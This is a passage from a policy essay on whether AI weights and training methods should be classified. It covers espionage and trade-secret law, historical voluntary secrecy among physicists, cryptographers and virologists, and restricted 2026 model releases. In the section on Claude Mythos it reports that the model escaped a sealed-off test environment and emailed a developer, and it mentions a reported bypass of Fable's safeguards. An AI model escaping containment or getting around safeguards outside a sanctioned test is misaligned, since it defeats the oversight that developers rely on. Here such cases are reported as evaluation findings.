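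| Trade secret theft | The same, for a secret connected to a product or service in commerce | Intending someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and intending or knowing that the owner will be harmed | Anyone | 10 years |
| Export violation | Exporting a controlled item without a required licence | Wilful | Anyone handling items under US export rules | 20 years |
| Espionage Act | Giving national defence information to someone not entitled to it | Wilful; for unwritten information, also reason to believe it could harm the US or help a foreign country | Anyone, with or without a clearance | 10 years; life, or sometimes death, for passing it to a foreign government |
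| Atomic Energy Act | Disclosing Restricted Data | Intent to harm the US or help a foreign country, or reason to believe this will happen | Anyone | Life with intent; 10 years with reason to believe |
| Breach of an invention secrecy order | Disclosing the invention | Wilful, and knowing of the order | Anyone who knows of the order | 2 years |

The maker of the hacking model could fairly easily show that its weights are a trade secret.

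Under the Atomic Energy Act, government staff and contractors who knowingly disclose Restricted Data to an unauthorised person, but without the state of mind listed in the table, face only a fine of up to $12,500.

### What a classification marking adds

The Espionage Act protects "national defense information" and does not itself require the information to be classified. Congress passed the Act in 1917, more than 20 years before Roosevelt's first classification order. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read the phrase broadly to include activities related to national preparedness as well as the armed forces.

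Courts have narrowed the meaning of "national defence information" by asking whether the information was closely held. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), an appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of a man who had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry, because he had compiled them from public sources. The weights of the hacking model are not public, but a company guards them, and judges have usually asked whether the government kept the information secret. A prosecutor who called unclassified private weights national defence information would be taking a considerable risk.

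A classification marking makes a prosecution under the Espionage Act much easier to prove. It is evidence that the government held the information closely and that an official expected harm from disclosure. It also makes it hard for the accused to claim ignorance, particularly if they signed a nondisclosure agreement. The Act doesn't define who is "entitled to receive" information, so courts look to the clearance rules. The jury still has to decide whether the information relates to national defence, and the defence can argue that officials classified something trivial.

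A few narrower offences do depend on classification. One covers classified information about codes and communications intelligence, and another covers government staff and contractors who take classified documents home.

Sentences for disclosing classified information can also be much longer. In 2024 a judge gave Jack Teixeira, a young Air National Guard member, 15 years for sharing classified documents with friends in an online chat group. He had not sold them. The comparison with Ding is rough, since Teixeira's documents concerned a war in progress, but trade secret law would not have covered what Teixeira did.

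### Four people and the hacking model

The criminal liability that classification adds would make very little difference to some of the people most likely to disclose the hacking model or its recipe. This suggests that criminal liability is not the main protection classification offers.

An employee who copies the weights and sells them to a foreign broker already commits trade secret theft. Peter Williams, a general manager at an American defence contractor, pleaded guilty to two counts of that crime for a very similar sale. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager of U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, he stole at least eight components for hacking into computers, meant only for the US government and selected allies, and sold them to a Russian broker that advertised that its customers included the Russian government. The department's *Former General Manager of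 U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* adds that he had to forfeit $1.3 million, along with cryptocurrency, a house and other property.

Classifying the weights would raise the possible sentence to life if the buyer was a foreign government, and prosecutors would no longer have to prove that the weights had commercial value. But seven years in prison is already a serious penalty. Classification would matter more if the employee posted the weights online for free, because trade secret theft requires intent to benefit someone economically and the Espionage Act does not. In a trade secret case, prosecutors could argue that everyone who downloaded the weights would benefit, but a jury might not accept this about an employee who sincerely thought the public should have them.

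An engineer who takes know-how to an American rival is harder to prosecute. Anthony Levandowski, who worked on Google's self-driving cars and later became an Uber executive, pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts of trade secret theft and was sentenced to 18 months, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Levandowski's downloads left a record, but an engineer who remembers how to generate practice break-ins may leave none. Employees may also lawfully take general skills to a new job.

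If the method were classified, the engineer would probably commit a crime by explaining it to an uncleared colleague, even if this neither helped the rival nor hurt the old employer. Classification would therefore broaden criminal liability for the kind of leak that worried RAND's experts most. Prosecutors would still have to find out about the conversation, and honest engineers would have to work out which parts of their experience they could mention in a job interview.

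Current law does not punish a university researcher who independently discovers the same method and publishes it. The researcher has stolen nothing, export rules exempt published research, and the work involves no patent application or nuclear data. Classification under the existing order would not change this, because the government does not own the work. A "born secret" law for AI would make publication a crime, subject to constitutional limits on such bans. Criminal liability would then be almost the only protection, since nobody would have vetted the researcher or secured their laptop.

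A longer prison sentence would do almost nothing to deter a hacker who copies the weights from an office abroad, because the hacker has already broken American laws on computer intrusion and theft and will probably never be tried in an American court. The government often turns to sanctions instead. For example, the Treasury Department has frozen the American assets of Zhou Shuai and his Shanghai company, which it says employed hackers backed by China. In February the government began using a newer law that imposes sanctions specifically for trade secret theft, according to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. In October it used the same law against Ding's company and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had backed the company. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft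 of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their debt.

Even a foreign defendant that appears in court can be hard to convict. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes how the Justice Department dropped its charges against the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, mid-trial.

The claim about criminal liability is therefore mostly wrong for thieves, though it mostly holds for people who have stolen nothing. Classification would help against hackers only by requiring isolated computers and strict access rules, which a company can also adopt on its own.

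### Trying a case without revealing the secret

Prosecutors have to prove what the accused disclosed, and doing so in open court can spread it further. In trade secret cases, the judge can order protections for confidential evidence. Ding's indictment described the stolen documents only in general terms, such as design documents for chip software. In a 1998 case about a cancer drug, a federal appeals court held that people charged with attempting or conspiring to steal a trade secret have no right to see the secret, since they can be guilty even if the information was not a trade secret.

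Cases involving classified information can also lead to graymail, in which a defendant threatens to reveal such information at trial unless the government drops the charges. The defendant may be bluffing or may need the information for the defence. Congress responded with the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980. The defence must say before trial which classified information it expects to disclose, and the judge decides in a closed hearing what is relevant. The government may then offer an unclassified summary or admit the facts that the information would prove. The judge accepts this if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defence. If it does not, and the attorney general still refuses disclosure, the judge can dismiss the charges.

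In 1989 a judge dismissed the case against Joseph Fernandez because the attorney general would not release information that the judge thought the defence needed. Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica, had been charged with lying about the Iran-Contra affair.

Someone accused of selling classified weights of the hacking model might argue that the weights came from an obsolete version and could harm nobody. The defence could then request records of the foreign networks that the current version had entered. An intelligence agency would be very reluctant to release those records, and a summary saying only that the current version was "better" would give the jury little basis for judging the claim.

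Cases about weights should still be easier to try than cases about methods. An expert can show that two files are identical by comparing their digital fingerprints, without showing the jury the weights. If a training method fits into a few sentences, any witness who explained why it was valuable would probably give it away. The defence would also want to show that foreign researchers had already published something similar, and the prosecution could answer only by saying exactly what was different. Prosecutors might well not bring such a case, which would weaken the threat of prison for people who leak methods.

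### Whether the threat of prison deters

Little direct evidence exists on what deters people from stealing AI secrets. Research on ordinary crime generally finds that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. If that holds for engineers, raising the maximum sentence from ten years to life would achieve less than detecting thefts sooner. Ding had signed a confidentiality agreement and his employer logged file transfers, but his first uploads went undetected for 19 months.

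Heavier penalties have not stopped everyone with a clearance from selling secrets. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold them to Moscow on and off for more than 20 years before his arrest in 2001. But prosecutions are a biased sample because they leave out people who considered selling a secret and decided it was too dangerous. There must be some such people, and a highly paid AI researcher has a lot to lose from even a short sentence. The threat probably works best on people with that much to lose and worst on committed spies, who may expect a foreign government to get them out.

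## Voluntary restraint in physics, cryptography, virology and AI

Scientists have sometimes withheld dangerous results voluntarily. American physicists did so in 1940, some cryptographers let a spy agency read their papers in the 1980s, and two leading journals held back research on bird flu for several months from late 2011. If AI researchers could do the same, the government might not need a secrecy law, or might need only a much narrower one.

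### The physicists of 1939 and 1940

In January 1939 news reached New York that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more neutrons, these could split other nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes Szilard's campaign to stop physicists outside the dictatorships from publishing on the subject.

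Szilard approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission released neutrons. According to Weart's summary, the letter said only that physicists might need to hold back results and that Szilard would cable if they agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard did, without mentioning secrecy, and no cable came. In March Joliot's group announced in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

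Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing and had asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. On March 31 their ally Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them yet. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it, though he doubted it would work.

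Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy on principle and didn't believe that everyone would obey a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. His group might also lose funding if others published first. He had also read that an American news service had reported related work in Washington. That work concerned a harmless side effect of fission, but it looked as if the Americans were already releasing results. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, instead attributes his refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*.

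On April 22 the French group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Germany wrote to two government ministries about it, and the British physicist George Thomson decided to warn his own government. One group's refusal had ended the agreement and helped start the official research Szilard feared.

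His second attempt went better. In February 1940 he held back his own paper on reactors, and that spring he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay one predicting the element later called plutonium. But in June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium. They had failed to see what their work had to do with fission, and publishing it broke no agreement.

The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a review committee under the National Research Council. He wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send him fission papers before printing them. The committee released the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so their authors would still get the credit. Within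 a few weeks the system covered all American fission research, without government participation. German troops were by then pursuing the defeated French army, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

### What the graphite secret achieved

The best-known result that the physicists withheld was Fermi and Herbert Anderson's finding, in spring 1940, that graphite absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and graphite was much easier to get than the main alternative, heavy water. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but he agreed when George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked too.

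In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured a much higher neutron absorption in graphite than the Americans had. Germany went on to rely on heavy water, which it never had enough of. *Piles of piles* (2020) repeats the usual view that Bothe's error made the Germans drop graphite as a moderator. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Mark and Scher, who treat the physicists' secrecy as a precedent for classifying AI research, quote a similar judgement by Arvin Quist, the historian of classification.

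*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) gives a different account of why Germany gave up on graphite. Physicists express neutron absorption as a cross section, or effective target area. The American figure for carbon was 3.0 millibarns. Bothe's was 7.5, give or take 1, and a German colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8. Bothe's figure was too high partly because his graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. He had burned some of the graphite to check the ash for impurities, but nobody then knew that much of the boron escapes during burning.

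Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the impurity but considered purer carbon practically impossible to produce. Park and colleagues argue that this was reasonable. American manufacturers had an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, while Germany was short of coke of any kind and needed it for steel.

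If they are right, the secret probably mattered much less than Weart and Quist suggest. With Fermi's figure, the Germans would have known a year earlier that pure graphite was worth having, but they would still have lacked the coke to make it. Secrecy also misled allied reactor scientists in Britain, who followed French colleagues who had fled there in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice. Weart thinks the American measurement could have led them to a different approach.

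### The cryptographers and the National Security Agency

Cryptographers in the 1970s had no common enemy to unite them, and many distrusted the NSA, whose director wanted them to keep quiet. The agency feared that published research would help foreign governments protect their messages. In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting on his own, warned an engineering society that an upcoming conference might break arms export law. Martin Hellman of Stanford then presented his students' papers for them, on the advice of a university lawyer who thought a professor would be easier to defend in court. The government took no action. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), Inman, then the NSA's director, first tried to get a law like the Atomic Energy Act. An internal NSA history calls his bill "dead on arrival".

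Inman then turned to persuasion. In 1980, at the NSA's request, the American Council on Education formed the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. Wallerstein (1982) reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members, who had not sought security clearances, could not judge how much secrecy was needed.

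Under the system they recommended, authors could send a paper to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or accept the result. George Davida, whose cipher device the government had briefly made secret in 1978, was the only member to dissent. He feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

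By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, settling both cases to the authors' satisfaction. But Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, called the voluntary review system a failure, writing that researchers had largely ignored it and that the NSA had threatened to enforce restrictive laws instead. "Ignored" seems too strong, since the field published fewer than 100 papers a year. However, researchers might have sent the NSA some of the 46 even without the system, since the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already gave the agency all its cryptography results.

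The NSA was not satisfied either. It worried that a single "blockbuster" paper might still be published, and that a journal might accept a paper before the agency had finished reading it.

Accounts differ on how long the system lasted. Inman recalled that it lasted about a decade, then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) says it was still in effect, with few requests for changes and no lasting harm to research. Both accounts could be true if the procedure remained in place after most people had stopped using it.

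A dispute in 1989 shows how weak voluntary restraint in cryptography had become. Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented, was by then at Xerox, which would not let him submit a paper on encryption to a journal. John Gilmore, a programmer, had a copy and sold nothing to the NSA, so he released it. In a post to an online forum, *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (Gilmore, 1989), he wrote that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from Xerox. According to a newspaper report, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, Xerox said that the agency had asked it not to publish, but denied that it had held the paper back for fear of losing business. The NSA said it had no record of reviewing the paper. If Gilmore's account is right, Xerox held the paper back because the NSA was a large customer, and that pressure failed as soon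 as the paper reached someone who didn't depend on the NSA's business.

The review probably prevented little harm. Inman later said that foreign governments and companies had adopted strong encryption much more slowly than he expected. He had also come to worry about thefts from poorly protected American companies. He said that if he were deciding again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make good encryption available.

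### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the NIH on research that could be misused, read the papers before publication. In December the board asked the journals to publish the general findings but leave out details that would let others make the virus.

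The request was not binding, but *Science* and *Nature* complied, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, a report by CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota. Both research teams also complied. But public health officials needed the details to watch for dangerous mutations in wild viruses, and nobody had a secure way to give the details only to them. MDedge reports that in February 2012 a World Health Organization panel supported publishing both papers in full.

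The board met again in March, after the authors had revised their papers and supplied new data. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further changes. The majority now thought that the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also worried that other countries would stop sharing information if the United States appeared to withhold something useful to public health. The minority concluded that Fouchier's paper would directly help someone misuse the research.

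Experts who had the full papers and a classified briefing still split 12 to 6, which suggests how hard such judgements are. The board said that reviewers should identify dangerous research early, not when a manuscript is ready to print. By then the results existed, and the researchers had a strong interest in publishing them.

American officials accepted the new advice, but the restraint on Fouchier was no longer voluntary. CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* reports that the Dutch government was using export control law to stop him from sending his revised paper to *Science*. He later got permission, and both papers appeared by the end of June 2012. The delay gave officials time to write a policy on such research, but the journals printed most of what the board had wanted to remove.

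### From GPT-2 to unpublished training methods

AI's first well-known attempt at restraint came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

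OpenAI alone asked for restraint on GPT-2, reviewed the risk and decided when to lift the restraint. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so the episode is weak evidence of whether a delay would help with a dangerous model. At the time, outsiders could undo a delay cheaply by copying the model. Copying a frontier model now costs far more, which makes withholding weights more effective, at least until training gets cheaper.

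The larger change since then is that companies say less about their methods. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and was delaying "strategic" ones about generative AI by six months. These companies review their own papers for their own reasons, and have no known equivalent of Breit's committee. The voluntary government testing set up in June 2026 applies to models, not papers.

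### Silence for safety and silence for profit

Outsiders can't see whether a company is hiding its training recipe to prevent misuse or to keep it from competitors. One clue is who still receives the information. Breit's committee sent withheld papers to other physicists who could use them. A company acting only for safety might share a method for making models refuse dangerous requests, even with its closest rival, while hiding one that makes models better at hacking. A company acting for profit would hide whichever method gave it the bigger lead.

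Restraint motivated by safety also tends to involve a sacrifice. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a nonprofit, published the weights and code of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, but left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data. This made the model less useful to legitimate virologists and gave the institute no obvious commercial advantage.

Commercial secrecy still protects against spies, but only as long as secrecy is profitable. DeepSeek and Moonshot presumably publish many of their methods because openness helps them attract users and engineers. Commercial secrecy can also hide things the public needs to know, such as a flaw in a company's safeguards.

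### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

The physicists' agreement held once a small number of people shared an urgent fear and trusted the person reading their papers. The number of participants matters because one defector can reveal the secret. If each group independently had a 95% chance of keeping quiet, six groups would all do so about 74% of the time, but 50 groups only about 8%.

Frontier AI partly meets this condition. Only a handful of companies can train the largest models, though thousands of people work on them. Research on methods is far more widespread. The main AI conferences draw tens of thousands of people, whereas cryptography had a few dozen researchers when the NSA began its reviews. Breit could reach almost everyone through a few editors because nearly all important American physics papers went through the *Physical Review*, but AI researchers can post papers online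 without an editor's approval.

The companies lack the shared motive that the physicists had by June 1940. American developers may all fear Chinese spies, but they also compete with each other, and Chinese developers have no such reason to stay silent. The companies' position is closer to Joliot's in 1939, when he expected to lose money and credit by waiting while others published.

A trusted reviewer would be the hardest thing to find. Breit's reviewers were fellow physicists, but a reviewer from a rival AI company would learn what the author's employer wanted to hide. A government reviewer would face the same suspicion as the NSA did, and might struggle to explain an objection without revealing secrets. Reviewers would also sometimes repeat the Berkeley physicists' mistake and fail to see how a general method relates to hacking.

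Voluntary restraint seems much more promising for one narrow class of results, software flaws. Security researchers commonly report a flaw to the software's maker and wait for a fix before publishing it. The maker of the hacking model could do the same with the flaws its model finds. The software's maker is the obvious party to tell, both sides want the flaw fixed, and the secrecy can end once it is. None of this is true of the training recipe. A company that had fallen behind might publish its recipe to attract engineers or weaken the leader, and its competitors could not stop it.

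## Claude Mythos and plans to keep stronger models secret while weaker ones are sold

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations. This was roughly how security researchers handle a software flaw, telling the people who can fix it before anyone else. Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, reports that in Anthropic's tests the model found vulnerabilities in all operating systems and browsers. In another test, Anthropic asked it to try to escape from a sealed-off computing environment, and it got out and emailed one of the developers.

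The main worry was that Mythos could exploit flaws as well as find them. Just Security points out that it could do so without human help, perhaps within minutes or hours of finding a flaw, whereas experts normally need a lot of time and money to exploit one. This could allow many more governments and criminal groups to carry out advanced attacks.

### Project Glasswing and the public version

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its models.

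By June 2 the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It also said it could not safely offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone without much stronger safeguards. It said it had not yet built such safeguards and knew of no other developer that had.

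One week later Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) explains that Fable 5 is Mythos with added safeguards. If a question touches on hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. At first Anthropic did not tell users when suspected distillation had triggered a switch. AI researchers objected, and within two days it apologised and made those switches visible too.

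Three days after the safeguards became public, a reported way around them led the Commerce Department to issue its export directive. Anthropic called the weakness minor, but the episode suggests its caution on June 2 was justified.

Anthropic has kept offering two versions since the government lifted the directive. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable with its safeguards, while security teams and biologists have to pass vetting to use Mythos.

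The public and restricted products share the same weights, so if officials classified the weights of Mythos, Anthropic could not keep selling Fable from ordinary commercial servers. It would need a separate model for the public, such as an older or smaller one, and customers would lose the stronger model's help with tasks like French translation as well as with hacking.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

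In June the government asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, before launch. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first such request to an American AI company. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI linked it to the June 2 executive order, whose testing framework did not yet exist.

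On June 26 OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that it had shared the participants' names with the government. But Quartz (2026) describes a staff memo in which chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer". If so, officials could veto individual sales even though they had issued no order.

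OpenAI did not rate the model at its own highest level of hacking risk. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the strongest version found bugs and the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI accepted the limits as the quickest way to a general release, but said such a process should not become the long-term default. The government cleared the model on July 7, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) dated the public launch to July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

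Neither release involved classification. Anthropic chose its own original partners, and OpenAI agreed to a request. Either company could still have published a paper on how it trained its model.

### Proposals for a formal tiered regime

Under a formal tiered system, the newest models would stay classified, and companies would sell weaker or older ones after a lag. Several writers have proposed or predicted parts of this system, but not the lag.

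Arnold sorted models into three tiers by risk but gave no date on which a high-risk model would move down a tier. Harris and Harris would let their joint project sell models once it could do so securely. A forum post from May 2026, *Dawn of the “national security” tier of AI*, predicted that models above a certain level of general intelligence would go into a separate tier, run by companies in partnership with the government. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that the government will start with reporting duties, then put conditions on releases, and later add classified development streams and secure facilities for selected models, while the companies remain privately owned. Neither of these two forecasts recommends the outcome it describes.

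Officials can't hold back a model they don't know about, so any lag would require them to know what companies have built, but the June order mainly concerns models that a company plans to release. In *Under the Radar*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, proposes that the government learn of any model that matches or beats its developer's previous best on the classified hacking tests, even if the developer never intends to sell it. The paper suggests extending the voluntary scheme, requiring companies to give agencies access, or having companies report regularly, perhaps every month.

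It is also unclear who would set the lag. In June alone, the White House, the Commerce Department and the NSA each helped decide which models to test or restrict, and the Cairo Review concludes that officials, AI companies and cloud providers improvised. For a model classified under the ordinary order, the lag would last until the declassification date or event chosen by the classifying official.

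An event would suit AI better than a date, but each likely candidate has a drawback:

- *Defenders have repaired the flaws the model found.* A strong model keeps finding new ones, so this point may never come.
- *The safeguards work.* Officials could test this, but Fable 5 shows how soon someone may find a way around them.
- *A foreign developer releases an equally capable model.* The American public would never fall behind, but release might come before the repairs were finished.

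### How long a lead lasts

Suppose foreign rivals trail American developers by G months, and the government holds each American model back for L months. Officials and their chosen partners then have the model's abilities to themselves for whichever period is shorter:

exclusive months = min(L, G)

If an American model is withheld from sale for longer than foreigners take to match it, they get an equally capable model before the American public can buy the American one. The public is then behind for the difference between the two periods.

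The most recent estimates of G compare closed models with open-weight ones, the best of which are Chinese. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them was about three months behind the best public closed models on general tests. For hacking the gap is wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of work by a research group that tracks AI progress, put it at six to seven months in October. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

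The table uses Raschka's figure and the middle of Epoch AI's range. The last row is the default ten-year term for classified information.

| Months held back | Exclusive months if the gap is 3 | Months the public is behind | Exclusive months if the gap is 6.5 | Months the public is behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 | 9 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 120 | 3 | 117 | 6.5 | 113.5 |

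Holding the hacking model for three months does not put the public behind foreigners on either estimate. After about six and a half months, further secrecy no longer keeps the capability exclusive, even on the longer estimate. If the government held back every new model for a year, the American public would always be behind foreigners, by 5.5 months in hacking and 9 months in general ability. For scale, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its own index of general ability in 2026, and compared it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

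Americans could download the foreign model, since its weights would be public. They would have equally good tools, but American companies would lose the customers. To prevent that, the government would have to ban the foreign model too, and Americans would be among the few people who could not lawfully use it.

The estimates also depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not, so Raschka's three-month estimate may be too low.

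All these gaps also leave out unreleased models. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the best unreleased models were about two months ahead of the public ones. If the company finished the hacking model on January 1 and would normally have released it on March 1, a gap of 6.5 months counted from release would end in mid-September. The government would then have up to 8.5 exclusive months, and a 12-month hold would leave the public 3.5 months behind instead of 5.5. But Chinese developers also have unreleased models, so a foreign government might have the same abilities some time before outsiders could measure them.

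The lead of unreleased models over public ones may be growing. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from the summer, guessed that public models would trail internal ones by three to six months. In August, Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”* reported a claim by Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Anthropic had finished training a model called Metis in February but had not launched it. Patel added that the widening gap made it harder for open-weight developers to catch up. If he is right, G is not fixed, and holding models back would lengthen it somewhat.

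A company that acts alone has much less time, because its nearest rival is usually another American company. OpenAI reported on June 26, 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, that GPT-5.6 was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing attacks. A rule that binds every American developer has an advantage here, because only the lead over foreign developers would then matter.

### Whether defenders can use the time

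The best argument for a delay is that defenders can repair software before attackers get the same tools. Glasswing shows that defenders will use the time, and Lawfare lists Mozilla and the security company Palo Alto Networks among those that did. Lawfare also describes Mythos as easy to deal with in some ways. A few organisations control much of the world's important software and can send out repairs. Nobody can do the same for people's immune systems, so a few months' delay would probably help less against a model that could design pathogens.

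Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. It thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools. By June, Glasswing had reached about 200 organisations, at most about one in a thousand of that number. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino support giving defenders a head start but argue that it works only if agencies and companies share the flaws they find quickly enough to fix them.

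Security fixes can also help attackers, because a fix shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. The head start on a flaw therefore ends when its fix becomes public, even if the model that found the flaw is still secret.

A secret tier would also give intelligence agencies a reason to want some software flaws left unfixed. The Cairo Review cites reports that the NSA was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. If those networks run the same software as American hospitals, fixing a flaw protects the hospitals but also closes the NSA's way in. Intelligence agencies might therefore ask for a longer lag, even if officials had set it for defenders' benefit.

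Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open-weight models had already made the debate about restricting Mythos moot. That seems premature, since AISI found in July that open-weight models were at least four months behind in hacking, which is long enough to fix a lot of software. But Uren's argument is a good one against a lag of a year or more between the secret models and the ones sold.

### Power, revenue and internal use

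Restricted access gives a lot of power to whoever draws up the list of approved users. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes security companies rushing to get access because the two developers decide who can use the best tools. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but warns that permanent ones would concentrate power in a few companies and agencies and draw money away from better defences. It notes that the administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. If officials drew up a classified list instead, rejected applicants might never learn why they were turned down.

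Delaying a model's release also loses money that would pay for the next model. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* points out that rivals could try to win over OpenAI's business customers during every week of the preview. Under the invented forecast used earlier to price a classified model, holding a model back for six months would cost about $250 million, a quarter of its expected lifetime profit.

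Some companies might accept keeping a stronger model secret if they could still use it themselves. *Model access for third-parties* put the chance that the public would never get a stronger generation than Mythos at perhaps 10%. A commenter objected that AI companies need better products to keep their revenue growing. So far the commenter has been right, since Anthropic has kept selling improved versions of Fable.

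But an unsold model can still be very valuable to its maker. The America First Policy Institute cites Anthropic's report that its staff produced eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they had on average before 2025, with AI writing more than 80% of it. If the government barred Anthropic from selling the hacking model but let the company's engineers keep using it, they could build the next model with a tool that no customer or smaller competitor had.

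Classification would limit that advantage, because only cleared staff could use the model. The institute found that more than half of the researchers at leading AI companies are foreign nationals, who can rarely get clearances. A company might have to take its best model away from these researchers, which would slow its work on the next one and give foreign rivals time to catch up.

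## Sharing secret AI with allies, from the nuclear break with Britain to the 2026 cut-off

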